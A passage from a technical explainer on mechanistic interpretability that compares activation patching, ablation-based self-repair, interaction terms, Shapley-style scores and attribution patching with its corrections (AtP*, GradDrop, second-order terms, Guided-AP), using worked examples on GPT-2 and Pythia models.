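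They then compared Pythia models of different sizes when ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution. In the 410-million-parameter model, the logit difference ended up about 0.05 higher than before the ablation, so a removal score would make the heads that produce the answer look slightly harmful. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the logit difference fell by 0.38.

One reason is that the suppressing heads normally take 1.1 logits off the right answer in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the ablation can release more suppression in the small model. Gupta and colleagues also held the responding heads at their clean outputs so that these heads could not adjust. In the small model, an ablation that removed 0.80 logits of direct contribution then lowered the logit difference by 0.73, whereas it raised the difference by 0.07 when the heads could adjust.

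The same removal score can reflect very different contributions in a small model and a large one. Size is unlikely to be the only factor, since McGrath and colleagues found 70% repair in a model with seven billion parameters. But they ablated whole layers on factual prompts, and Gupta and colleagues tested only one retrieval task.

### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the repairing part was already active, opposing the signal that the ablation removed, rather than a "backup" that starts working when another part fails. In each of four models with seven to nine billion parameters, they found one or two neurons responsible for just over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They moved these core neurons in steps between their value on a statement and their value on its opposite, for instance a true statement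 and a false one with the same wording. The position $\lambda$ is 1 at the original value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. At each step they measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict.

A unit that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak and then rise. Most of the later units instead followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

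The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 units. It was negative for 52 of these, so their contribution grew steadily as the signal faded. Lines fitted at three positions predicted the values at positions in between with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with a negative slope.

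Ordinary ablations also land at arbitrary points on this scale. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the false one. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to zero puts the true statement at $\lambda = -4$. This produces a signal for "false" four times as far from the midpoint as an actual false statement would, rather than removing the signal.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But the interventions differ, and moving a neuron to its opposite value does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector. The straight-line result also covers only values between those the units take on the two statements. It comes from a single true-or-false task and from units selected because their output vectors promote or suppress words about truth. It is good evidence against a switch in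 these units, but one could exist elsewhere.

### AND and OR in numbers

Self-repair is one case of a more general problem, which is that the effects of single components may not add up. Suppose components A and B both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise. In an AND circuit, a correct answer requires both components, while in an OR circuit, like the redundant heads discussed earlier, either is enough.

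| Measurement | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Noising A (A = 0, B = 1) | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Denoising A (A = 1, B = 0) | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Sum of the noising scores of A and B | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of the denoising scores of A and B | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of replacing both | 1 | 1 |

No sum of single scores matches the actual effect of 1. Under AND, each noising score equals the whole effect, so the noising scores add up to 2. Under OR, they add up to 0. Heimersheim and Nanda connect AND with heads in series, where a later head depends on an earlier head's output.

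### The interaction inside a patching score

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a formula for the gap between noising and denoising. They use terms from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The denoising score is the pure indirect effect (PIE), and the noising score is the natural indirect effect (NIE). (Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect matches denoising, so the labels vary between authors.) The two differ by an interaction term:

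$$\text{NIE}(c) = \text{PIE}(c) + \text{INT}(c)$$

$$\text{INT}(c) = m(x) - m\big(x' \mid c \leftarrow c(x)\big) - m\big(x \mid c \leftarrow c(x')\big) + m(x')$$

The interaction term combines the clean, denoised, noised and corrupted runs. For A, it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ in the AND circuit and $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ in the OR circuit. A positive interaction means that the component has a larger effect when the rest of the model has its clean values, and a negative one means that it has a smaller effect.

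Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is the product of the change in the component, the change in everything that bypasses it, and the average curvature of the later computation. In the earlier example of $y = x_1 x_2$, the changes are 3 and 2 and the curvature is 1, which gives the surplus of 6. The interaction is zero if later layers only add the two changes. This rarely happens in a trained transformer, because the residual stream carries the input past every component and later nonlinear steps combine the two changes.

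When the two prompts differ only slightly, both changes are small. On subject–verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt switches one word between singular and plural, the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's heads correlated at 0.996. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. It was lower still in larger models, at 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for completing a range of years in GPT-2 XL.

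Some common test beds would hide the problem. Tracr compiles small programs into transformer weights, so researchers know the right circuit in advance. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was practically zero for every component, because each variable has a separate part of the residual stream. A method that does well on these programs may still do badly on a trained model.

### What each ranking misses

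For IOI with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the two scores give very different results on GPT-2 small. The ranks in this selection are out of all 144 heads, from most positive to most negative.

| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank, pure | Rank, noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
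| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Noising underestimates heads that write the answer. Putting the clean output of head 9.9, a name mover, into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Removing the head from the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294, about a ninth as much. Head 9.6, another name mover, gets a negative noising score. These low scores are probably partly due to the negative name movers, which have less to suppress once a name mover is gone. When all three name movers are removed, the negative name mover 10.7 no longer hurts the task, and its noising effect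 goes from −1.25 to 0.27. Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4 and 12 by pure effect but between 15 and 128 by noising.

Denoising underrates heads that help only when other heads are working. No name repeats in the corrupted prompt, so the rest of the model can make little use of the clean output of a single previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head. All nine of these heads rank in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising.

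Each way of removing or shrinking the interaction also hides some heads. Ranking by pure effect drops the heads that detect the repetition. Choosing nearly identical prompts shrinks the interaction but, as swapping the names showed, also drops the induction heads from the top 26. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the interaction next to the score, which takes only one more patched run per component. A large interaction is a warning that the score depends on the contrast between the prompts and on the state of other components.

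A large interaction doesn't show what role a component plays. Head 5.5 helps the task and head 10.7 hurts it, yet both have positive interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could match the signs to roles because Wang and colleagues had already sorted the heads into groups, partly by removing whole groups at once. The values would be harder to interpret in a model where many components share each function.

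### Removing several components at once

The interaction term of a single head also doesn't show which other components are involved. To find out, one can replace two components, or two groups, together:

$$\text{xINT}(A, B) = \text{NIE}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{NIE}(A) - \text{NIE}(B)$$

This cross-interaction is the change in A's noising effect when B is already noised. It is −1 for AND, because noising A then has no further effect, and +1 for OR, because noising A has an effect only when B is noised too.

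In the IOI circuit, the cross-interaction is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a previous-token, duplicate-token or induction head. This fits S-inhibition heads using what the earlier heads detect. Results for the backup heads are more mixed. Removing the name movers raises the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 are also labelled "backup" and have negative interaction terms, but their cross-interaction with the name movers is at most 0.02 in magnitude, so their interaction must be with something other than the name movers.

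MLP blocks can also compensate for each other. When GPT-2 small completes a range of years, removing MLP block 1 worsens performance by 0.374 and removing block 2 worsens it by 0.517. Removing both worsens it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the two separate effects, 0.891.

Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their corrupted values lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but doing the same to all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The drop was smaller with all heads replaced on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd prompts can't explain the result. Replacing the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact. Once the circuit heads have been replaced, replacing the other heads raises it by about 1.08, because without the circuit they push the output toward the wrong name. Whether these 118 heads help or hurt the task depends on the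 circuit heads, so no fixed score for them could be right in both situations. This also matters for circuit faithfulness, which is measured by replacing everything outside a circuit at once.

Induction heads show both kinds of failure. In each of several models, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) took the five heads that most clearly behave like induction heads and replaced their outputs with means. The models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of their ability to benefit from repeated text. The smallest loss was in GPT-2 large, where other heads evidently compensated. In four other models the five heads mattered, but the effect of removing them plus the effect of removing the related heads around them was well over the effect of removing the whole group. The GPT-2 large result suggests that Rushing and Nanda's informal observation, that induction heads don't seem to be repaired, does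 not hold everywhere.

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* that leaving interactions unmeasured amounts to assuming they are zero. They suggest a check that takes little compute: ablate a set of components together and compare the result with the sum of the single effects. A difference shows that the components interact, but a match is weaker evidence that they don't, since positive and negative interactions may cancel.

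### Scores that average over groups

Since a component's effect depends on which others are intact, one remedy is to average it over many combinations. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, does this for every possible group $S$ of the other components:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, and $v(S)$ is the metric when the components in $S$ have their clean activations and all others have corrupted ones. The weights correspond to restoring the components in a random order and averaging what each adds. The shares of 6 and 5 from evenly splitting the interaction in $y = x_1 x_2$ are Shapley values.

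As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) sets out, this is the only rule with four properties:

- The scores add up to the total effect.
- Interchangeable components get equal scores.
- A component that never changes anything gets zero.
- The scores for a sum of two metrics are the sums of the scores for each.

The number of combinations to evaluate doubles with every additional component. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies the formula to the query, key and value inputs of a single head, which have only eight combinations. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$, too many to evaluate without sampling. KernelSHAP fits the scores by weighted regression on a sample of combinations, and would recover the exact values if it used all of them.

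Exact Shapley values add up correctly, but they don't distinguish two components that need each other from two that can replace each other. In the AND circuit, A adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its score is 0.5. In the OR circuit, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its score is also 0.5.

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, therefore computes a separate interaction score for pairs of inputs. For each sampled group $S$ it takes

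$$v(S \cup \{i, j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

and averages the results. For the two circuits this gives 1 for AND and −1 for OR, which separates them. Among 144 heads there are 10,296 pairs, however, and each needs several runs for every sampled group.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use a simpler regression. Their method, COAR, repeatedly ablates a random 5% or 10% of the components and records the output. It then fits one weight per component so that the sum of the intact components' weights, plus a constant, predicts the output as closely as possible.

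Weights fitted to random ablations predicted the effects of ablating new random groups of components better than adding up the effects of ablating each component alone. In a vision transformer with 82,944 components, the average correlation with the actual outputs was 0.76 for the fitted weights and 0.65 for the sum of single effects. In a convolutional image classifier with 22,720 components, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.34. Fitting the weights took between 50,000 and 200,000 random ablations, depending on the model, which is roughly 2 to 22 times as many as ablating each component once.

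The fitted model is still a sum, so it has no term for interactions, and its weights depend on how many components are ablated in each run. Suppose each component is ablated independently with probability $p$. The fitted weight of A is the average output with A minus the average output without it, which is $1 - p$ in the AND circuit and $p$ in the OR circuit. At $p = 0.05$ the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, almost the same as the noising scores of 1 and 0, so components in a redundant pair would still get almost no weight.

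A larger $p$ would reveal them, but the weights would describe a more heavily damaged model. Weights fitted at one level of damage also predict effects at another level imperfectly. In the vision transformer, weights fitted with 5% of the components ablated predicted the results of ablating 10% with a correlation of only 0.58.

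## Attribution patching: estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching estimates the results of all the separate patched runs at once by assuming that the metric changes in a straight line as an activation changes. Near the clean activation $c(x)$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$m(x \mid c \leftarrow a) \approx m(x) + \big(a - c(x)\big) \cdot \nabla_c m(x)$$

where $\nabla_c m(x)$ is the gradient, with one slope for each number in the activation. Patching sets $a$ to the corrupted activation $c(x')$. Putting this into the definition of the patching score cancels $m(x)$ and leaves

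$$\hat{s}(c) = \big(c(x) - c(x')\big) \cdot \nabla_c m(x)$$

The estimate is the dot product of the activation difference and the gradient. If a head's output is $(3, 1)$ on the clean prompt and $(1, 2)$ on the corrupted one, and the gradient is $(0.5, 0.2)$, the estimate is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.2 = 0.8$.

One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives all the activations, and one backward pass from the metric gives all the gradients. Estimating the effects then takes only multiplication and addition. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the whole calculation takes about as long as four forward passes. Patching every head of GPT-2 XL separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as many.

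Nanda originally described the denoising version, which uses the same activation difference but takes the gradient from the corrupted run:

$$\hat{s}_{\text{denoise}}(c) = \big(c(x) - c(x')\big) \cdot \nabla_c m(x')$$

The estimate is exact if the metric is linear in the component being patched, even when components multiply each other. In the earlier example of $y = x_1 x_2$, with clean values 4 and 3 and corrupted values of 1, the estimates are $3 \times 3 = 9$ for $x_1$ and $2 \times 4 = 8$ for $x_2$. These equal the exact replacement effects, so attribution patching double counts in the same way as exact patching.

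Nonlinearity matters more for larger changes. Nanda found the linear approximation decent for small activations, such as head outputs, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream at one position. One cause is layer normalization, which divides the stream by its scale. The clean and corrupted streams may have similar lengths but point in quite different directions, which makes a linear approximation inaccurate. Nanda suggests holding the scale fixed during the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues tested this on a toy model consisting only of normalization. Fixing the scale improved the estimate in nearly all cases where the clean and corrupted vectors were more than 60 degrees apart, but often made it worse when they were closer, as they usually are when the patch changes a single head or neuron.

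### From components to edges

Testing an edge exactly takes a path patch, and edges far outnumber components. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to edges without adding a backward pass. What component B reads from the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs. Adding a small vector to A's contribution to that sum therefore has the same effect as adding it to B's input directly, so the gradient for the edge equals the gradient at B's input:

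$$\hat{s}(A \to B) = \big(A(x) - A(x')\big) \cdot \nabla_{\text{input of } B}\, m(x)$$

The first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver. The three passes supply both factors, and each edge then needs one dot product, but the number of dot products grows with the square of the number of components. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in a 2.8-billion-parameter model the dot products already take more computation than the factors, even if each MLP block counts as a single component.

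Edge attribution patching averages each edge's absolute score over a set of prompt pairs and keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. Syed and colleagues compared it with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which tests edges by exact patching and removes those with little effect. They checked how well each method recovered three circuits that earlier researchers had traced by hand, for IOI, completing a range of years, and completing Python docstrings in a small model. Edge attribution patching recovered the known edges best on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence as its metric did best on the third.

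The scores themselves were much less accurate. On the docstring task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues take as a sign that attribution patching roughly doubles the true effects. The slope is weak evidence for that, because an $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and two sets of scores with that correlation and equal spread would produce a slope of about 0.52 anyway. A few outlying edges from the embeddings provide better evidence of overestimation. When the researchers moved these edges gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial gradient exaggerated the total change.

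Poor scores can still produce a good circuit because choosing edges only requires separating large effects from small ones. Suppose four edges have exact effects of 3, 1, 0.1 and 0, and the estimates are 1, 3, 0.2 and 0. The estimates swap the two largest effects, so $R^2$ is only 0.09, but the top two edges are still correct. Also, $R^2$ compares the estimates with exact patching, while circuit recovery compares them with edges that people selected. Syed and colleagues point out that such circuits are imperfect.

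Edge attribution patching can also recover a circuit well overall but recover some parts of it poorly. For IOI, only six edges outside the hand-traced circuit scored beyond ±0.25. Inside the circuit, edges from the name movers and negative name movers had clearly nonzero scores, but scores for edges from the previous-token, duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads centred on zero. A short list of the top edges would therefore tend to cover the end of the circuit and leave out the beginning. On the docstring task, running ACDC on the edges that edge attribution patching had kept worked better than edge attribution patching alone.

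### A saturated attention weight

A simple case shows how far off a single estimate can be. If a head attends to only two positions, its softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the first position's attention score minus the second's and $\sigma(z)$ is the weight on the first position. Suppose $z$ is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Calculation | Drop in attention weight |
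|---|---|
| Exact: $\sigma(6) - \sigma(0)$ | 0.498 |
| Estimate from the gradient at 6: $0.00247 \times 6$ | 0.015 |
| Estimate from the gradient at 0: $0.25 \times 6$ | 1.5 |

When the sigmoid's input is 6, the weight is already 0.998 and the curve is almost flat. In this region, called saturation, the gradient is near zero even though a large change in the input would matter. Noising uses the gradient at 6 and estimates only 3% of the true drop. Denoising uses the gradient at 0 and estimates three times the true change, which is impossible because the weight must lie between 0 and 1.

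Attention weights close to 0 or 1 are common. The example also applies to more than two positions, because when a patch changes a single key, the weight on that key's position is a sigmoid of its score however many other positions there are. Kramár and colleagues compared estimated and exact ranks in Pythia-12B, using the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:" with Beijing as the corrupted city. Many of the components that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose replacement substantially changed an attention weight.

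Their fix is to calculate the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, they combine the corrupted query with the clean keys to get the patched attention weights $w'$. With $w$ for the clean weights, the estimate becomes

$$\hat{s}(q) = (w - w') \cdot \nabla_w m(x)$$

In the sigmoid example, $w - w'$ for the first position is the true change, 0.498. The estimate can still be wrong if the metric is nonlinear in the attention weight, but the flat part of the softmax no longer affects it.

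Keys are harder because one key affects the attention weights at every later position. Recomputing all the weights for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But replacing one key changes only one score in each softmax, and the other weights keep their proportions to each other. One number per query and key is enough to compute the new weights, so the time grows only with the square of the prompt length. The correction for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes. On the Barcelona prompt, the correction removed most of the false negatives among attention components.

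For MLP neurons, Kramár and colleagues avoid much of the problem more simply, by applying the estimate to a neuron's output (after the nonlinear function) rather than its input (before it). The exact effect of replacing either one is the same, but the metric depends more linearly on the output.

### Effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues found that false negatives can also occur without a flat function, when a component's direct effect on the metric and its indirect effect through later layers have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Self-repair makes such cases likely. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the exact total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by only 10%, the estimate is $1.0 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the correct value.

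Their remedy, GradDrop, runs one backward pass for each of the model's $L$ layers. Each pass sets the gradient through one layer's contribution to zero, which removes every path through that layer. GradDrop then averages the absolute estimates:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{GD}} = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat{s}_\ell(c)\right|$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.0, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping each of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is $1.1/11 = 0.1$. This equals the exact effect only by coincidence, since a model with 24 layers would give about 0.05. Either value is high enough to keep the component from being missed. GradDrop only helps with ranking,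 because it discards the sign and doesn't aim to recover the size of the effect.

Some evidence suggests that cancellation caused the false negatives. Of the three MLP neurons whose ranks GradDrop improved most, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The median ratio among neurons with a direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

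Kramár and colleagues combine the recomputed softmax with GradDrop and call the result AtP*. They tested it on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting how many forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest exact effects and confirm them by patching. Plain attribution patching beat every method that didn't use gradients, such as patching components in random order or in groups. It did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated texts than on carefully matched prompts. AtP* improved on plain attribution patching, although GradDrop takes extra backward passes, which are wasted when cancellation hasn't hidden any effects. They recommend AtP* for a single prompt pair. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompts, so for scores averaged over many pairs they recommend leaving out GradDrop and using the softmax correction for attention components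 and plain attribution patching for neurons.

These results concern how components rank, and Kramár and colleagues did not test how closely the estimated effect sizes match the exact ones. On IOI, AtP* ranked components notably worse when the target was the denoising effect, and the researchers had no satisfactory explanation. One possible explanation, based on the sigmoid example, is that the gradient on the corrupted prompt can exaggerate effects instead of hiding them.

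### Bounding what the estimate missed

No correction guarantees that every important component ranks high, so Kramár and colleagues also provide a statistical check. They set aside the top-ranked components, for example the first 1,024, and patch random subsets of the rest. Each subset includes a given component with a small probability $p$, such as 1%. To estimate a component's own effect, they subtract the average effect of subsets without it from the average effect of subsets with it.

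A t-test then checks whether the data rule out a true effect of at least $\theta$. The smallest $\theta$ that the test rules out for every remaining component, at say 99% confidence, is an upper bound on the largest effect that the ranking missed. Sampling more subsets tightens the bound. In one of the paper's examples, this procedure found the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, which had no large miss, the bound kept falling with more samples.

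The check assumes that the components' effects are roughly additive. If components interact in pairs, the estimate for a component is off by $p$ times the sum of its interactions with all the others. At $p = 0.01$, interactions that sum to 5 shift the estimate by 0.05, which is small compared with an effect of 1 but as large as an effect of 0.05. The bound also covers only components with large exact effects, so it cannot reveal redundant heads.

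### Metrics that are flat at the clean run

Attribution patching fails for every component at once when the metric's gradient is zero on the clean run. KL divergence from the clean output has this problem. The divergence is never negative and equals zero on the clean run, so the clean run is its minimum, all gradients there are zero, and every component gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues used metrics such as the logit difference for this reason.

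In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) found a less extreme version of this with the training loss. He trained five copies of a two-layer transformer to track nested brackets, replaced components with their average activations, and compared the measured increases in loss with the estimates from attribution patching. The correlations were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59. In Pythia-70m, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, the correlation for whole layer blocks was 0.05, and the estimates were 10 to 100 times too small. Averaging the gradient along the path between the two activations, a method the next section covers, raised the correlations to over 0.9995 in the small models and 0.98 in Pythia-70m.

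McCann's explanation is that training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is small and mostly noise. If the loss is $a^2$ and the activation is at 0, the gradient is zero, yet moving the activation to 2 raises the loss by 4. This explanation fits the bracket models, which solve their task almost perfectly. The slope of the loss with respect to the right answer's logit is the answer's probability minus 1, so it approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. The explanation fits Pythia-70m less well, because a small language model gives most correct next tokens a probability well below 1. Also, training to a minimum makes the gradient with respect to the weights small, but not necessarily the gradient with respect to the activations, which attribution patching uses. The size of the patched components may matter more in Pythia-70m, since each was an entire block.

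The negative correlations are also weak evidence that the estimates reliably ranked components backwards. Each was computed from ten components, and a correlation across ten points has to reach about 0.63 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Only one of the five values is even borderline. The results do show that the estimates were useless here, but attribution patching can work on fully trained models. Kramár and colleagues also used such models, with the log probability of one chosen answer as the metric, and the method ranked heads and neurons well.

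### The second-order term

The next term of the Taylor expansion describes how the gradient itself changes along the patch. Let $\delta = c(x') - c(x)$ be the change in the activation, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of the metric's second derivatives with respect to that activation. Then

$$s(c) = \hat{s}(c) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta - \text{remainder}$$

*When Attribution Patching Lies* uses the second term in two ways. Subtracting it gives a corrected estimate, and its size relative to the first estimate gives the reliability score:

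$$R = \frac{\left|\delta^\top H \delta\right|}{2\,\left|\hat{s}(c)\right|}$$

Despite the name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. At $R = 1$, the second term is as large as the estimate and could double or cancel it. The researchers flag components above a threshold, usually 0.3.

The formula needs only the vector $H\delta$, not the whole Hessian, which would take far too much memory to store. The dot product of the gradient and $\delta$ is a single number, so a second backward pass through it gives $H\delta$. In the models the researchers timed, the estimate and correction together took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching alone.

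In the sigmoid example, the second derivative at 6 is −0.00245 and $\delta$ is −6, so the second term adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 36 \times 0.00245 = 0.044$ to the estimated drop of 0.015. The reliability score is $0.044 / 0.015 \approx 3$, ten times the threshold, so the method correctly flags the estimate. But the corrected drop is still only 0.059, while the true drop is 0.498. The curvature at 6 gives little more information than the slope because the steep part of the sigmoid is too far away.

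The remedy is to take several smaller steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each. With five steps, from 6 to 4.8 and so on down to 0, the estimated drop is 0.488. In theory, the bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

The reliability score can also be low when the estimate is bad, because a low score means only that the metric is close to linear at the starting point. In the denoising direction, the same patch starts at 0, where the sigmoid is steepest and its second derivative is zero. The reliability score is therefore zero and the one-step correction changes nothing, although the estimate of 1.5 is three times too large.

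On 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, the reliability score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the actual relative error. At the threshold of 0.3, it flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. Most of the misclassifications were among the quarter of components with the smallest activation changes or effects. Among the rest, a badly estimated component had a higher score than a well-estimated one more than 97% of the time.

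### Where the curvature comes from

*When Attribution Patching Lies* attributes most of the error to the downstream network's response rather than to nonlinearity at the patched component. The main evidence is a comparison, for MLP neurons, between the metric's second derivative with respect to a neuron's input $z$ and the activation function's second derivative, $f''(z)$. In three model families, the metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as $f''(z)$, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimate with $\tfrac{1}{2} f''(z)\,\delta^2$ produced errors above 750%.

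This comparison doesn't fully separate the two sources, however. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d^2 m}{dz^2} = \frac{dm}{df}\, f''(z) + \frac{d^2 m}{df^2}\, f'(z)^2$$

The first term is the local curvature, scaled by how strongly the metric depends on the neuron's output. Only the second term comes from downstream curvature. Comparing the total with $f''(z)$ alone omits the scaling factor, so the mismatch could arise even if local curvature caused most of the error.

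The paper's error figures suggest that, for neurons, the activation function is often the main source of error. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for patches on a neuron's input and 4.3% for patches on its output. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4% and 6.2%. Both kinds of patch have the same true effect, and only the activation function lies between them, so most of the error in the input estimates seems to arise there. For attention heads, the patch replaces the head's output, so any curvature must come from later computation. A correction based on the whole network can work in either case because it captures both sources of error.

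### What the correction changes

Plain attribution patching can underestimate an important head, such as head 4.11 in GPT-2 small. This is one of the two previous-token heads in the IOI circuit, although *When Attribution Patching Lies* labels it a duplicate-token head. Its exact effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates 0.174, which ranks it 27th, just outside a circuit of 26 heads. The reliability score of 1.32 flags it, and the correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. On this task, the correction increased the overlap with the true top 10 from 80% to 90% and with the true top 20 from 95% to 100%. It barely changed the correlation of the overall ranking, so it mainly helped with components near the cutoff.

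The selected results below show how much the correction helped across models. The error is averaged over the five heads with the largest exact effects and given as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
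| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error because the patch is so large that the curvature at its starting point doesn't describe the rest of the path. The same problem can occur with a sigmoid. If its input moves from 2 to −4, the true drop is 0.86 and the plain estimate is 0.63. Correcting for the curvature at 2 adds 1.44, giving a drop of 2.07. This is too large because the curve flattens out again long before −4. A high reliability score is therefore a reason to patch the component exactly or use several steps, since a single correction may make the estimate worse.

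The factual recall results are harder to interpret. Enough small steps should reproduce the exact effect, but five steps still left errors of 41% and 49%, barely better than one step. Either the metric's slope changes very sharply somewhere along these patches, or something other than smooth curvature causes the error. Attribution patching estimates on such prompts therefore need to be checked against exact patching, even after the correction.

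### Learning from a few exact measurements

Researchers usually check the largest estimates by patching those components exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use some of these exact measurements to improve the estimates for components they never patch. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on the observation that many estimation errors on the same prompt have the same sign.

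Guided-AP sorts a layer's components by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and patches a few components from each. Each patched component's error is its exact effect minus its estimate. The method then adds the median of these errors to the estimate of every component it doesn't patch, and uses the rest of its budget to patch the components with the largest estimates. The median works better than the mean because a few errors are huge. If the sampled errors are −0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the median is 0.02 but the mean is 0.09, which would overcorrect almost every component.

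Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with using the same running time to verify more of the largest estimates. Guided-AP used 256 exact measurements per MLP layer, which has 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B. In that model, its average error was 17% lower on IOI, 26% lower on factual recall and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B, its average error was 14% to 18% lower.

The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead added the median error of the verified top components to the remaining estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings, nearly doubling on IOI in Gemma-2-9B. Components with large estimates have unusual errors, so measuring them reveals little about the errors in the rest.

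Guided-AP offers almost no advantage for finding the most important components in these tests, however, because both methods identified the ten neurons with the largest effects almost perfectly. Guided-AP's lower average error comes from the thousands of neurons that neither method patches, so it helps when someone wants accurate scores for a whole layer.

The saving in time also depends on the task. On IOI in Gemma-2-9B, verification had to patch 2,416 neurons per layer to bring the total error down to 1% of the total effect, which took 16.4 seconds. Guided-AP reached the same target in 2.1 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, the errors were concentrated in so few neurons that verifying 32 of them was enough. That took 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for Guided-AP. On factual recall, Guided-AP missed the 1% target, ending at 1.2%.

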